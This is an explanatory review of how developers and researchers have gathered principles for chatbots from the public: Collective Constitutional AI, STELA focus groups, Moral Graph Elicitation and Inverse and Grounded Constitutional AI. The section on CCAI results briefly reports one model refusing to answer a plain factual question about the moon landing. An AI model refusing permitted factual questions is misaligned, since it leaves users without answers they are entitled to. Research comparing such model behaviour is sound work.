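# Gathering principles for AI from communities after Collective Constitutional AI

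## The 2023 experiment and the choices it made

The companies that build AI chatbots decide how they should behave, such as which requests to refuse, whether to take a side in a political argument, and how blunt to be. Norm elicitation is any procedure for finding out from people how an AI system should behave. In one of the best-documented attempts, in 2023, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, then trained a model on the result. They called the method Collective Constitutional AI (CCAI). Other projects have gathered principles in different ways, including STELA, Inverse Constitutional AI, CIP's later Community Models and OpenAI's public survey on its Model Spec. Some of that work did not draw on the 2023 experiment, but the experiment is a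 good point of comparison because its organisers wrote down most of the judgment calls they made.

### Constitutions and preference data

In this field, a constitution is a written list of principles that developers train or prompt an AI model to follow. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) introduced the term and a training method of the same name. The method takes a model that has been trained to be helpful but not to avoid harmful answers, and trains it further in two stages.

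In the first stage, the developers give the model prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. In one of the paper's examples, a user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi and the model recommends an app. The developers then instruct the model to criticise its answer using a principle and to rewrite it. In this example, the rewritten answer calls the plan an invasion of privacy and advises against it. The developers repeat the criticism and rewriting several times, drawing a principle at random each time, and fine-tune a model (train it further) on the final revisions.

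In the second stage, the fine-tuned model produces two answers to each prompt, and a model picks the one that better fits a principle from the constitution. The developers use many thousands of these choices to train a preference model, which scores any answer. Reinforcement learning then trains the chatbot to produce answers that score well.

People used to do the picking. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method at the time, paid workers compare pairs of answers and developers train the model on their choices. These records, called preference data, show which of two or more answers a person preferred, but usually not why. Bai and colleagues pointed out that a typical dataset holds tens of thousands of these labels, and that nobody can feasibly summarise them. Their own constitution had around ten principles, which anyone could read in a minute. *Alignment as Jurisprudence*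 (2026) likewise argues that the public can understand and debate written principles far more easily than the opaque choices of crowdworkers.

The drawback of legible principles is that they have to be interpreted. A recorded preference is a choice between two actual answers, while "be respectful" settles nothing until it is applied to a case, and in Constitutional AI another model applies it. Bai and colleagues used their constitution only for the harmlessness half of the training and kept human preference labels for helpfulness, which mattered in 2023.

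In a footnote to "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback", Anthropic's researchers conceded that they had picked the principles in a "fairly ad hoc" way and that a larger set of stakeholders should redevelop them. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) acted on this, reasoning that if written principles could steer a model, members of the public could write them.

### Recruiting, proposing and voting

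Anyone gathering principles for AI from a community must choose whom to ask, what those people react to, how to combine their views, who writes the principles, and what the principles change. The later methods differ from CCAI, and from one another, on all five choices.

The first choice was whom to sample. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) reports a sample of 1,002 US adults, which a survey company balanced by age, gender, income and geography. The company's tools did not allow balancing by race. The researchers also screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI, because pilot participants without that background had submitted off-topic or unintelligible statements. Anthropic's October 2023 blog post announcing the experiment, also titled *Collective Constitutional AI*, reproduces the two screening questions. They asked what topics people had discussed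 with friends or family in the past month and what news articles they had read in the past four months. Only people who chose generative AI both times could take part. Huang and colleagues assumed that this would not bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023. But having heard of ChatGPT is a much weaker requirement than having recently both read about generative AI and discussed it, so the sample probably represents Americans who were already paying attention to the technology.

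Participants used Polis, an online tool in which people submit short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on each other's. Its makers present it as a way to scale up deliberation by mapping opinions (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021, *Polis*). The organisers added 21 seed statements to show what a usable contribution looked like, and based seven of them on Anthropic's existing constitution. They required each person to cast 30 votes before adding a statement, which reduced duplicates and nonsense. Participants voted on general sentences about an AI, such as "AI should be respectful", without seeing chatbot answers, and their votes did not record their reasons.

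The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. CIP alone moderated the statements, using criteria fixed in advance, and kept 275. Many of the rest were duplicates or gibberish, but the moderators also removed proposals that they judged technically infeasible or more about product features than values. They removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no means of reporting anything. Anthropic acknowledged that reasonable people could disagree with some of these decisions. Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that the seed statements affected the outcome, because the public added so many statements that only the first few voters would have seen mostly seeds. That argument addresses how often people voted on the seeds, but not the seeds' influence on the style and subject of what people went on to write.

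### Group-aware consensus

The organisers chose among the 275 statements using group-aware consensus rather than total support. This score ranks a statement highly only if every opinion group tends to support it. Polis finds the groups by placing participants on a two-dimensional map, where people who vote alike are close together, and then dividing the map with a clustering algorithm.

Huang and colleagues define the score of a statement as a product over the groups: for each group, take the estimated probability that a random member votes "agree", and multiply these probabilities together. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, from the organisation behind Polis, explains how to estimate them. Divide the agree votes by all votes cast, after adding 1 to the top and 2 to the bottom, so that the estimate is one half when nobody in a group has voted yet. In full:

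GAC(s) = product over all groups g of (1 + agree votes on s in g) / (2 + votes cast on s in g)

Take a population with a group of 80 and a group of 20, in which everybody votes on two statements.

| | Agree in group of 80 | Agree in group of 20 | Overall support | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement A | 76 | 4 | 80% | 77/82 × 5/22 ≈ 0.21 |
| Statement B | 56 | 14 | 70% | 57/82 × 15/22 ≈ 0.47 |

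Statement A wins a straight vote, but Statement B ranks higher on group-aware consensus because most of the small group rejects A. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* is therefore slightly inaccurate when it describes CCAI as "a kind of rule by the majority", since a statement with majority support can lose if most of its supporters are in one group.

However, the protection covers only minorities that the clustering identifies. If one participant in twenty were blind, and blind participants were spread evenly across both groups, they could all reject a statement and barely lower its score.

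Polis reported two groups, and Huang and colleagues give their sizes as 708 and 386 in the raw data, before invalid participants were removed. This does not necessarily mean the public was divided. *It Takes Three to Converse* (2026), a study of 119 Polis conversations, found that the software's search for groups starts at two, so it cannot return a single group however much people agree. If two groups hold nearly the same views, the score is roughly the square of overall support, which gives almost the same ranking as a plain vote.

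People agreed with each other on most statements. The median score was 0.70, and for the median statement the shares voting "agree" and "disagree" differed by about 75 percentage points. Two of the statements that failed for lack of consensus took opposite positions, one putting the common good above individual rights and the other putting individual liberty above collective welfare. A method that selects for agreement will leave such disputes out of the constitution, so the trained model gets no guidance on them from the public.

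### From statements to principles

The scores rank the statements but don't determine how many to include. The organisers counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's own constitution and took statements from the top of the public's list until they also had 95. They matched the number because they were not changing the training algorithm and expected it to work best on a constitution similar in length and density to Anthropic's. The resulting cut-off was a score of 0.723, which with two groups means about 85% support in each. Neither statement in the worked example comes close to that score.

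Researchers then merged overlapping statements, with three people working separately and settling their differences by discussion, and turned each result into an instruction for comparing answers. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." Merging kept popular ideas from gaining extra weight through repetition, but Anthropic admitted that keeping the duplicates might have preserved majority opinion better and that it was unsure of the trade-off. The organisers also considered putting every public statement word for word into a fixed template, but decided against it because the result would have looked unlike a constitution they knew worked. The edited list went straight to training, and participants had no chance to accept or reject the finished text.

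Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* compares the 75 public principles with the company's 58. About half the concepts overlap, according to the researchers' hand count, which used one- or two-word labels. The public list puts more weight on objectivity and on accessibility, including for people with disabilities, and more of its principles describe behavior to aim for than behavior to avoid. The principles also vary in quality. "Choose the response that has the most good qualities" and "Choose the response that is most worthwhile" presumably won wide agreement because they contain nothing to disagree with, and it is hard to see what a model could learn from either.

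### What the principles changed

Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitution, one using the public's list and the other Anthropic's. The models were about equally capable, scoring 72.3% against 72.4% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 85.6% against 85.2% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The clearest difference was on BBQ, which tests whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question lacks the information needed to answer it. The public model showed less bias in all nine social categories. One of the larger drops was for disability, which fits the principle on accessibility, but that principle may not be the cause because the experiment swapped whole constitutions and cannot isolate the effect of a single line. Anthropic called the difference in bias clear but small.

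Human raters who chatted with both models found them about equally helpful. Anthropic's blog post reported no significant difference in harmlessness, but the later paper gives Anthropic's constitution a lead of 22 points on the Elo scale, a rating system borrowed from chess, and describes the gap as "only just" significant. Under the usual Elo formula, a 22-point lead means winning about 53% of comparisons, so the disagreement matters little.

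The two models' political leanings hardly differed either. Both models' answers to opinion polls resembled those of liberal Americans more than those of conservatives. The public model matched every political group slightly less well, by 2 to 3 percentage points. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the model declining more often to give an opinion. But it answered questions of fact more readily. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

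None of these tests measures whether the model obeys its constitution, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had yet to investigate how far such a model follows any specific principle. The organisers trained both models on the same prompts, which Anthropic later called "likely a mistake" because some of the public's principles may not have been relevant to those prompts. Both models also learned helpfulness from the same human preference data. Since the prompts were meant to teach harmlessness, a principle such as "Choose the response that is most creative" had few chances to affect the model. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the differences between the models were small because the public and the company want much the same thing or because much of the public's list never had an effect.

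### Anthropic's constitution in 2026

Anthropic has since given up the list format. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which took effect in January 2026, explains the company's reasons at length, and in it Anthropic generally prefers good judgment to strict rules. Anthropic said it had sought feedback on the document from outside experts and earlier Claude models. The company's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI*, from May 2026, describes talks with scholars, clergy and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. Anthropic hopes these talks "might inform" the constitution and plans to talk to more groups, but it does not mention another public vote.

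## STELA: focus groups with marginalised communities

Researchers at Google DeepMind held focus groups to collect rules for chatbots between December 2022 and March 2023, months before Anthropic announced CCAI. The participants came from four communities with a history of marginalisation in the United States: women, Latino people, African Americans and Southeast Asians. *STELA* (Bergman, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) reported the results a year later, by which time it could cite CCAI.

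The STELA researchers called their list a ruleset, another word for a constitution. They argued that developers usually write such lists with experts, or from existing documents, or by instinct, and so leave out the people a badly behaved chatbot is most likely to harm. They therefore gave each community its own sessions, whereas CCAI's scoring could overlook a small minority.

### From sample dialogues to rules

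STELA's participants reacted to examples of what a chatbot might say, rather than voting on general statements as CCAI's did. To produce the examples, the researchers recruited four experts on online abuse, each assigned to one community, to list themes such as the insinuation that Latino people are in the country illegally. The researchers then prompted Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model, to play both a user trying to provoke offensive answers and the chatbot giving them, which yielded hundreds of dialogues per theme. For each session, they chose six to ten borderline dialogues, skipping those that were plainly harmless or very toxic, so that participants would have something to say about them.

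The 44 participants each received $150. Before the session, they rated the dialogues for appropriateness on a seven-point scale and could explain their ratings. They then met online for 90 minutes in groups of four to six, with two sessions per community. A professional moderator took them through the dialogues one at a time, and after discussing each one they rated it again without seeing each other's scores. In each community's first session, the moderator also asked what themes were missing, and the researchers used the answers when preparing the second.

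In one dialogue, a user from rural Southeast Asia asks about a scholarship for a doctorate at Berkeley. The chatbot suggests the user is likely to qualify, then reverses itself when told that the user has worked as a software engineer for five years. One participant said the chatbot should have admitted that it could not judge and referred the user to someone who could. Another worried that the answer might discourage a person from pursuing higher education altogether.

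Two of the authors separately turned such comments, including complaints and suggestions for better answers, into rules. When a participant said that a reply "came off as judgmental and mean", they wrote "Chatbot should not be rude or judgemental towards the user." They kept a rule even if only one of them had spotted it. They then merged similar rules from different communities. The Latino groups had produced a rule against assumptions about users and their preferences, the Southeast Asian groups one against assuming preferences, and the women's groups one against making "too many assumptions". The merged rule forbids the chatbot to assume anything about the user, including identity and intentions, unless the user has stated it. This is stricter than the women's groups' rule, since "too many" implies that some assumptions are fine.

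The final list had 38 rules. Four outside experts checked the wording against the participants' remarks. A separate review, covering legal standards and human rights, found some conflicts with what participants wanted, but the researchers left its comments out of the list because the review was not meant to represent the participants. As in CCAI, the process did not include a step for participants to accept or reject the finished text.

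### Comparison with developers' rules

Bergman and colleagues compared their list of rules with the lists for Anthropic's Claude, DeepMind's Sparrow and Meta's Llama 2. They sorted every rule into ten categories, and some rules went into more than one, so the percentages below are shares of all the category labels a list received.

| Category | Claude (82 labels) | Sparrow (24) | Llama 2 (15) | STELA (47) |
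|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 0% | 4.2% | 0% | 21.3% |
| Helpful | 4.9% | 16.7% | 6.7% | 19.1% |
| Considerate | 15.9% | 4.2% | 0% | 12.8% |
| Humble (admits uncertainty, avoids assumptions) | 4.9% | 4.2% | 0% | 12.8% |
| Factual | 2.4% | 8.3% | 6.7% | 10.6% |
| Harmless | 30.5% | 37.5% | 73.3% | 10.6% |
| Honest (about being an AI and what it can do) | 15.9% | 20.8% | 0% | 10.6% |
| Formal | 3.7% | 4.2% | 0% | 2.1% |
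| Respects human rights | 11.0% | 0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| Deferential (puts humanity before itself) | 11.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Participants in every community asked for unbiased answers, and they repeatedly complained that the chatbot gave no sources. Neither human rights nor existential risk came up, though Claude's list covers both. Bergman and colleagues suggest that people who are used to having their experiences dismissed may be especially keen for a chatbot not to dismiss them, but they describe this as conjecture.

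The real contrast is probably smaller than it appears in the table. The experts had supplied themes about hateful speech, so the procedure would not have led participants to discuss an AI seeking power. The researchers had also removed the most toxic dialogues, which left participants with less to object to under "harmless". The remaining dialogues were full of veiled stereotypes, which gave them plenty of reasons to complain about bias.

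Claude's 0% for "impartial" also depends on how the rules were coded. ETCentric's *Anthropic Shares Details of Constitutional AI Used on Claude* quotes a rule from Anthropic's 2023 list to choose the response that is "least racist and sexist". STELA's own example of an impartial rule, which is against prejudice towards racial, cultural or religious groups, is much the same idea. The coders evidently put Anthropic's version in another category, perhaps human rights, which they defined to include freedom from discrimination. Anthropic's list was also bound to score on human rights because it drew on the UN's Universal Declaration, as Fortune (2026) noted.

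The participants' comments are better evidence of what the focus groups added than the percentages are. A chatbot attributed the shortage of African Americans in the technology industry to their more limited access to computers and the internet. One participant called this "partly correct" and said it ignored the worse services that states provide to black schools. Women discussing an answer about the wage gap accepted that it might be accurate overall but objected that it overlooked women who cannot or do not want to have children. Voting on a sentence like "AI should be respectful" would not have brought out either objection.

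The differences between the communities are harder to interpret. Helpfulness had its largest share among Southeast Asian participants, at 27% of labels, and consideration had its largest among women, at 19%. But that 19% is four labels, and the African American groups had three for consideration. Each community also saw dialogues built around its own expert's themes, so a difference between lists could come from the dialogues as easily as from the participants. Some rules were specific to one community. Latino participants wanted the chatbot to avoid the term "illegal aliens", and African American participants did not want it to infer race from skin colour.

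### The case for discussion

Bergman and colleagues preferred discussion to voting because people who hear others' reasons can understand their own preferences better and may develop more empathy. They also expected discussion to produce more specific rules. When rules are generic, the workers who apply them to a model's answers have to guess what they mean and often disagree. A record of participants' reasoning could guide these workers.

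The main text of the STELA paper does not compare the two rounds of ratings, a comparison that could have shown whether discussion changed anyone's mind. Better evidence comes from an event that Meta and Stanford University held in October 2023. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes how 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States spent a weekend discussing 38 proposals about chatbots in small video groups and questioning experts. A control group of 1,108 people only filled in the surveys before and after. The researchers subtracted the change among the controls from the change among participants to isolate the effect of taking part.

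Of the 36 measures in that comparison, four shifted significantly in the United States, seven in Brazil, eight in Germany and eleven in Spain. At the 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about two per country, so the American result is weak and the Spanish one is fairly strong. The largest American shift was against letting chatbots use past conversations without telling the user. Participants' average rating of that proposal fell from 5.1 to 4.2, but the controls' rating also fell, by more than a third as much. STELA relied on conversation among participants, whereas this event also included briefing materials and expert panels, so the effect of conversation alone cannot be isolated from its results.

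So discussion can change some opinions, but most seem to stay the same. The stronger argument for STELA's format is that participants judged actual answers and gave reasons. *Chain of Alignment* (2024) argues that asking the public directly about rules mixes up what people value with their predictions of what each rule would do. STELA's participants did not have to make such predictions, but the researchers did when they wrote the rules, and they did not train a model to test their predictions. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether rules from communities reduce harm better than developers' rules do.

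The STELA researchers also concede that the study was neither fully deliberative, since the groups did not have to reach agreement, nor fully participatory, since participants did not use the chatbot or write rules themselves. Peter and Devlin (2025), in *Decentralising LLM Alignment*, credit the study with paying people well and giving them room to debate, but object that the researchers then merged everything into one list of universal rules and that participants had no power over any model. One rule, that the chatbot should not pretend to know the user personally, is sensible for an assistant but not for a video-game character who is supposed to be the player's old friend.

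*CALMA* (Soni, Raman and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) criticises the reliance on dialogues and themes that researchers had picked. In its pilot, a group of MIT students and a group of professionals from India held their own conversations with a history tutor, labelled its answers and then discussed the labels. Both groups complained of "bias", but the Indian group mostly meant religious and colonial bias, while the MIT group meant racial and cultural framing. STELA merged rules across communities partly because their wording was similar, so it may have combined rules that meant different things.

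### Moral Graph Elicitation

STELA needed eight moderated sessions to hear from 44 people, and two researchers to go through the comments. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) had a language model, GPT-4, interview 500 Americans to collect their reasons. The sample was representative by age, sex and political affiliation, and the median participant took 15 minutes.

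Each participant picked one of three questions a user might ask ChatGPT. In one, a Christian girl asks whether to have an abortion. In another, a parent asks how to handle a ten-year-old who won't do homework. In the third, a user asks what weapons the January 6th rioters used. The participant then said what ChatGPT should consider when answering. If the reply was a slogan, GPT-4 asked about choices the person had made in their life and what they had paid attention to at the time. It then wrote a "values card" with a title, a short summary and a list of things to attend to. One card, "Igniting Curiosity", lists signs of genuine curiosity in the user and opportunities to guide them towards their passions. The system merged near-duplicate cards.

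The researchers then ranked the cards. GPT-4 wrote short stories in which a person moves from one value to another, and participants said whether that person had become wiser. The researchers count a person as wiser if the new value clarifies what mattered about the old one or balances it against other concerns. For example, participants judged that a person trying to motivate a child grows wiser by moving from instilling discipline to igniting curiosity. Where a majority agreed, the researchers drew an arrow between the two cards for that context. They call the result a moral graph, and it had 85 values and 100 arrows.

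They used PageRank to find the top values. This algorithm, developed for ranking web pages, passes credit along chains of arrows. If some people think value A is wiser than value B, and others think value D is wiser than A, D gains from both judgments.

The researchers objected to voting and to scores that reward broad agreement. Values depend on context and people revise them as they learn, so in their view an average captures "the fat middle of wisdom, rather than the forward edge". Their best evidence is "Informed Autonomy", the value that came up most often among participants who had considered or had an abortion. It rose to the top of the PageRank order as more people took part, but slipped slightly in a count of direct votes. This is only one example, from 60 conversations.

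About 89% of participants felt well represented, and 89% thought their own value was in a fair place in the graph. About 70% agreed they had learned something about other people's values. Klingefjord and colleagues also ran two Polis exercises with 300 people each, one repeating CCAI's question and one using the abortion question. Their own method scored higher on every survey question they compared, but those questions measured satisfaction with the process. The researchers had not yet trained a model on the graph, so they could not compare the behavior each method produces.

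One reason for caution about the graph itself is that GPT-4 wrote the stories with instructions to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. The researchers accept that a convincing story might sway people, and running the same stories in the opposite direction would be a useful check. Participants were also as likely to select cards written for other questions (38.3%) as cards written for their own (38.2%). The researchers take this as evidence that the values generalise, but it could equally mean that many cards are too general to be tied to any situation, which is their own complaint about CCAI's principles.

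One of the transcripts they published shows a further problem. A participant who began by calling abortion murder ended up with a card called "Religious Adherence", about helping users follow their religious beliefs. The participant objected that their own faith forbade helping a Muslim or a Buddhist in this way. GPT-4 replied that the card "wouldn't be used to guide interactions with all users", although the graph is meant to guide a model's answers to anyone in a similar situation. The participant then accepted the card, "but only with fellow Christians", and the card does not include that condition.

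## Inverse Constitutional AI: extracting principles from recorded preferences

CCAI, STELA and Moral Graph Elicitation all asked people directly how a chatbot should behave. AI developers also have large datasets of people's choices between answers. Inverse Constitutional AI (ICAI) infers from these choices a short list of principles that would reproduce them.

Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, framed this as a search problem. Out of all lists of at most n principles, find the list c that maximises

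agreement(p_o, p_M(c))

Here p_o stands for the original choices, and p_M(c) for the choices a language model M makes between the same answers when its prompt includes the list c. Agreement is the percentage of pairs on which the two match, so guessing scores about 50%.

Findeis and colleagues built the method to interpret preference data. A short list of principles might expose a bias in the data, such as a tendency to favor long answers. The people who made the choices do not propose principles, and nobody asks them to approve the result. The method still matters for norm elicitation because it produces output in the same form as CCAI's constitution and requires only choices people have already made. OpenAI later inferred rules from people's rankings in its own public survey.

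### The five steps

In the simplest demonstration, Findeis and colleagues had a model write pairs of texts and labelled them by three arbitrary rules, with ten pairs for each. One rule was "prefer cats over dogs", and the others concerned T-shirt colours and ice-cream flavours. In a typical pair for the cat rule, both texts are funny stories about a person and a pet, and the label favours the story about the cat. The algorithm receives the texts and labels but not the rules.

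1. **Generate.** A language model looks at one pair at a time and suggests rules of ten words or fewer that might explain the choice. For a pet story it might suggest a preference for cats, but also for humour or a neater ending.
2. **Cluster.** A second model converts each suggestion into a list of numbers, so that suggestions with similar meanings get similar numbers, and a clustering algorithm groups them. Different wordings of the cat rule should end up together.
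3. **Sample.** The algorithm keeps one suggestion from each group, at random.
4. **Test.** A language model applies each remaining principle to every pair and records whether it favours the first text, the second or neither. The cat rule should be right on all ten pet pairs and irrelevant to the other twenty, while a rule about humour would probably be right only about half the time.
5. **Filter.** The algorithm drops principles that don't help to predict the labels, along with those relevant to fewer than 10% of pairs. It ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect ones and keeps the top n, which was five here.

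The best of the resulting lists included "Select the response that features a cat instead of a dog". With lists like this, the model matched 87% of the labels on average, compared with 38% when it was just asked to choose the better text. When the researchers replaced testing and filtering with random selection, the average fell to 52%. These scores come from the same 30 pairs that produced the lists.

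The paper describes the colour rule as green over blue, but the best list favours blue. That list matched 29 of the 30 labels, which would hardly be possible if it had the colour backwards, so the labels probably favoured blue, contrary to the paper's description. If so, the method worked as intended and revealed the preference in the data.

Principles are harder to extract from real conversations. Henneking and Beger (2025), in *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment*, found that the first step often produced principles too narrow to be useful, such as "Select the response that engages with the user's interest in Sahawiq" (a hot sauce). Kostolansky (2024), in an MIT thesis also called *Inverse Constitutional AI*, clustered the pairs first and then wrote a principle for each cluster. This failed to produce a constitution because the clusters followed the topics of the conversations rather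 than the preferences.

### Tests on human choices

AlpacaEval contains 648 pairs of answers, and four people judged each pair. It is hard to show on this data that a constitution helps, because language models' choices already match most ordinary preferences. On a sample of the pairs, GPT-4o matched the majority's choice 73% of the time without a constitution and 68% with one.

Findeis and colleagues therefore reversed every label, so that the answer people had rejected counted as the preferred one. They extracted constitutions from half of the pairs and tested them on the other half. GPT-4o's choices matched the flipped labels 61% of the time with a constitution and 34% without. One constitution, from a smaller version of the test, included the principle "Select the response that contains incorrect or nonsensical logic".

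So a short list of principles can help a model predict preferences on new pairs, even when they go against its usual choices. But reversing every label is a crude change, and a list could do well without capturing much about these annotators. Simply inverting GPT-4o's usual choices would have scored about 66%, better than the constitutions did. Findeis and colleagues suggest that a few contrary principles may be enough to put the model into an "opposite persona".

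Henneking and Beger's results on unflipped data are less impressive. They used comparisons that Anthropic had collected to train models to be harmless. The original ICAI method matched 60.7% of the choices in the test set, and their improved version matched 60.8%. A constitution of irrelevant rules, such as preferring cats to dogs, matched 56.6%, so the extracted principles improved on irrelevant ones by about four percentage points.

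The most relevant test for learning what a particular community wants used PRISM, a dataset of conversations in which participants rated chatbots' answers. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English speakers from 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, and these participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 models. Many conversations were about values or controversial subjects, and each rating is linked to a profile of the person who gave it.

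Kirk and colleagues found that participants born in one region (group A) ranked the model Mistral-7b unusually high, while those born in another (group B) ranked Llama-2-7b unusually low. Findeis and colleagues used ICAI to look for the reasons. They took 30 pairs in which group A had preferred Mistral-7b to another model, and 80 in which group B had rejected Llama-2-7b.

| | Group A's constitution | Group B's constitution | No constitution |
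|---|---|---|---|
| Group A's 30 pairs | 77% | 50% | 58% |
| Group B's 80 pairs | 38% | 61% | 57% |

Group A's lists mainly favoured concise answers, while Group B's often favoured more detail. This is only weak evidence that people in the two regions want different things from a chatbot. There were too few pairs to hold any back for testing, so each constitution was scored on the same choices that had produced it. One of Group B's lists included a principle favouring "freshness and deliciousness", which presumably came from a single conversation about food.

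The selection of pairs is a bigger problem, because Mistral-7b wrote the winning answer in all of Group A's pairs. The constitution may therefore only describe how Mistral-7b's answers differ from other models'. If Mistral-7b's answers tend to be shorter, for example, "be concise" would fit the choices of anyone who preferred them, wherever they were born. Running ICAI on the choices of people from other regions who also preferred Mistral-7b's answers would help settle this.

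### Several reasons for the same choice

The main objection to ICAI is that a choice alone doesn't show why the annotator made it. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a pair from HelpSteer2, a dataset in which annotators explained their choices. A user writes, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" One answer apologises for not speaking "whatever language that is" and asks the user to rephrase in English. The annotator preferred the other answer, which is longer, names the two unfamiliar words and asks for more context.

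The annotator's written explanation was about tone. The shorter answer seemed "a little snarky", and the request for English seemed dismissive. A model that saw only the choice could reasonably infer that people want more detailed answers. A constitution that rewarded detail would fit this choice but not the annotator's reason for it.

More data does not necessarily solve the problem. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) ran ICAI on PRISM with two language models. The constitutions matched 65.7% and 66.0% of the choices in the test set, but they had little in common. One included principles about understanding the user's concern and the context of personal relationships, while the other included principles about giving more detailed cleaning steps and practical advice on managing cash flow. The scores are too close to justify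 choosing one constitution over the other.

Findeis and colleagues accept that ICAI cannot reconstruct anyone's actual reasoning, and their software displays a warning about this. They add that people with bad intentions could pick whichever explanation of a group's choices supports a prejudice.

A principle that accurately describes people's choices may not be a rule they would want. On the unflipped AlpacaEval data, the best constitution began with "Select the response that includes redundant information". In PRISM, a principle favouring overly long answers predicted 58% of the choices to which it applied. Knowing about such habits before training on the data is useful to a developer, but a member of the public seems unlikely to propose either rule.

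### Grounded Constitutional AI

Bell and colleagues address this with Grounded Constitutional AI (GCAI), which adds two kinds of text written by people. The first is the reasons annotators gave for particular choices. A language model turns each reason into a general principle, so it doesn't have to infer the annotator's motive. The method then clusters these principles, summarises the five closest to the centre of each cluster, and scores the summaries by how well they predict the original choices.

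The second kind of text is general statements of what people want from AI. Bell and colleagues argue that choices between answers will rarely reveal a concern about something models already do well, or about a danger that seldom comes up. They took the general statements from PRISM, whose participants had described the "core principles" an AI should always follow before they talked to any model. This is close to what CCAI asked of its participants. Words related to safety appeared in 10.7% of the PRISM statements and 2.5% of the HelpSteer2 explanations, and words related to fairness appeared in 11.5% and 0.7%, respectively.

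Kirk and colleagues offer another reason to collect both what people say they value and what they choose. They asked participants how much they valued qualities such as factual accuracy and creativity, and later how much the same qualities had mattered in choosing a particular model. The answers were only weakly correlated, though the design of the task may be partly responsible. GCAI takes half of the constitution from each source without trying to reconcile them.

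General statements can't be scored on how well they predict choices, so GCAI ranks clusters of statements by how similar the statements in each cluster are, treating similarity as a rough sign of consensus. This is a much weaker measure than a vote, because a principle that three people phrased almost identically could outrank one that fifty people expressed in different ways.

To compare the methods, Bell and colleagues generated a ten-principle constitution with each and showed both to 51 people recruited online. Forty-one preferred GCAI's constitution for their own use, and ten preferred ICAI's. The split was almost the same when they chose for the US population, at 40 to 10 with one tie. But the difference almost disappeared when 50 other people rated the principles one at a time. Average agreement on a five-point scale was 4.57 for ICAI's principles and 4.44 for GCAI's. The largest gap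 on any measure was for fairness, where ICAI scored higher.

ICAI's list covers very little ground, which may explain the results more simply than Bell and colleagues' conclusion that a constitution is more than the sum of its parts. Two of its ten principles call for clear structure, two call for detail, and none mentions harm, honesty or bias. Each principle is hard to object to, so it gets a good rating by itself, but together they leave out much of what people care about. The participants' comments support this. Across the questions about personal use and the US population, all 70 answers that mentioned safety, ethics or fairness favored GCAI's list.

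This also makes the experiment hard to interpret. GCAI drew on both HelpSteer2 and PRISM, while ICAI had only HelpSteer2, and the principles on harm and impartiality that participants liked probably came from PRISM. So we can't tell from the comparison whether the written reasons helped. Participants may just have preferred a constitution that came partly from asking people what they want. A fairer test would compare ICAI with the half of GCAI that uses written reasons. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that both kinds of text should ideally come from the same population.

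The researchers also trained a model on each constitution. The two models scored nearly the same on tests of knowledge and social bias. However, on 100 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, they judged that the ICAI model made harmful or violent suggestions 37% of the time and the GCAI model 11%. The difference between the two models in the CCAI experiment was far smaller, perhaps because both of CCAI's constitutions dealt with harm, whereas ICAI's list did not.

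Bell and colleagues describe GCAI's output as a candidate constitution. They say its scores are not evidence of public support, because the people who supplied the data have never seen the principles. They call for ratification, in which developers would ask the people consulted whether they accept the finished text before training a model on it. The survey of 51 participants doesn't count as ratification, because they were a separate group choosing between two lists.

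*Democratic ICAI* (Kingslin, Natekar and colleagues, 2026), another successor, tries to recover the missing reasons without asking anyone for them. It uses simulated personas to debate why a person might have made each choice. The preference for the resulting constitutions came from language models rather than people.

### The executor problem

Suppose everyone agreed on a list of principles. Somebody would still have to decide what to do when the principles conflict. Take three principles and a choice between answers A and B:

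| Principle | Past choices it predicted correctly | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the more polite answer | 58% | A |
| Choose the shorter answer | 60% | A |
| Choose the answer that gives sources | 70% | B |

A majority vote picks A. A priority vote, Clifford and colleagues' term for following the most accurate applicable principle, picks B. A language model that reads all three might pick either, and it would be hard to check why. Clifford and colleagues use the term "executor" for whatever turns the principles into a decision, and argue that a constitution without one is incomplete.

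Clifford and colleagues measured how much the executor matters, using three datasets and six language models. Given the same principles, a model acting as judge and a simple majority vote agreed on 73% of pairs. Random choices would agree on 50%, so the result depends a lot on the executor. The judge also matched people's choices more often than the vote did, 64.5% of the time against 60.7%. They suspect that the judge fills gaps in the list of principles with its own preferences, in which case some of its accuracy doesn't come from the constitution.

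Better principles reduce the problem. The researchers' refined method, ICAI+, discards weak candidates early and has a model rewrite middling ones based on where they succeed and fail. Many of the rewritten principles include exceptions. For example, one favours answers that follow numerical limits precisely, unless this makes them inaccurate or incomplete. With the refined lists, agreement between the judge and the majority vote rose to 78%, and the majority vote's accuracy rose to 64.6%, close to the judge's 65.5%. A developer could then use the vote, which anyone can check, with little loss of accuracy.

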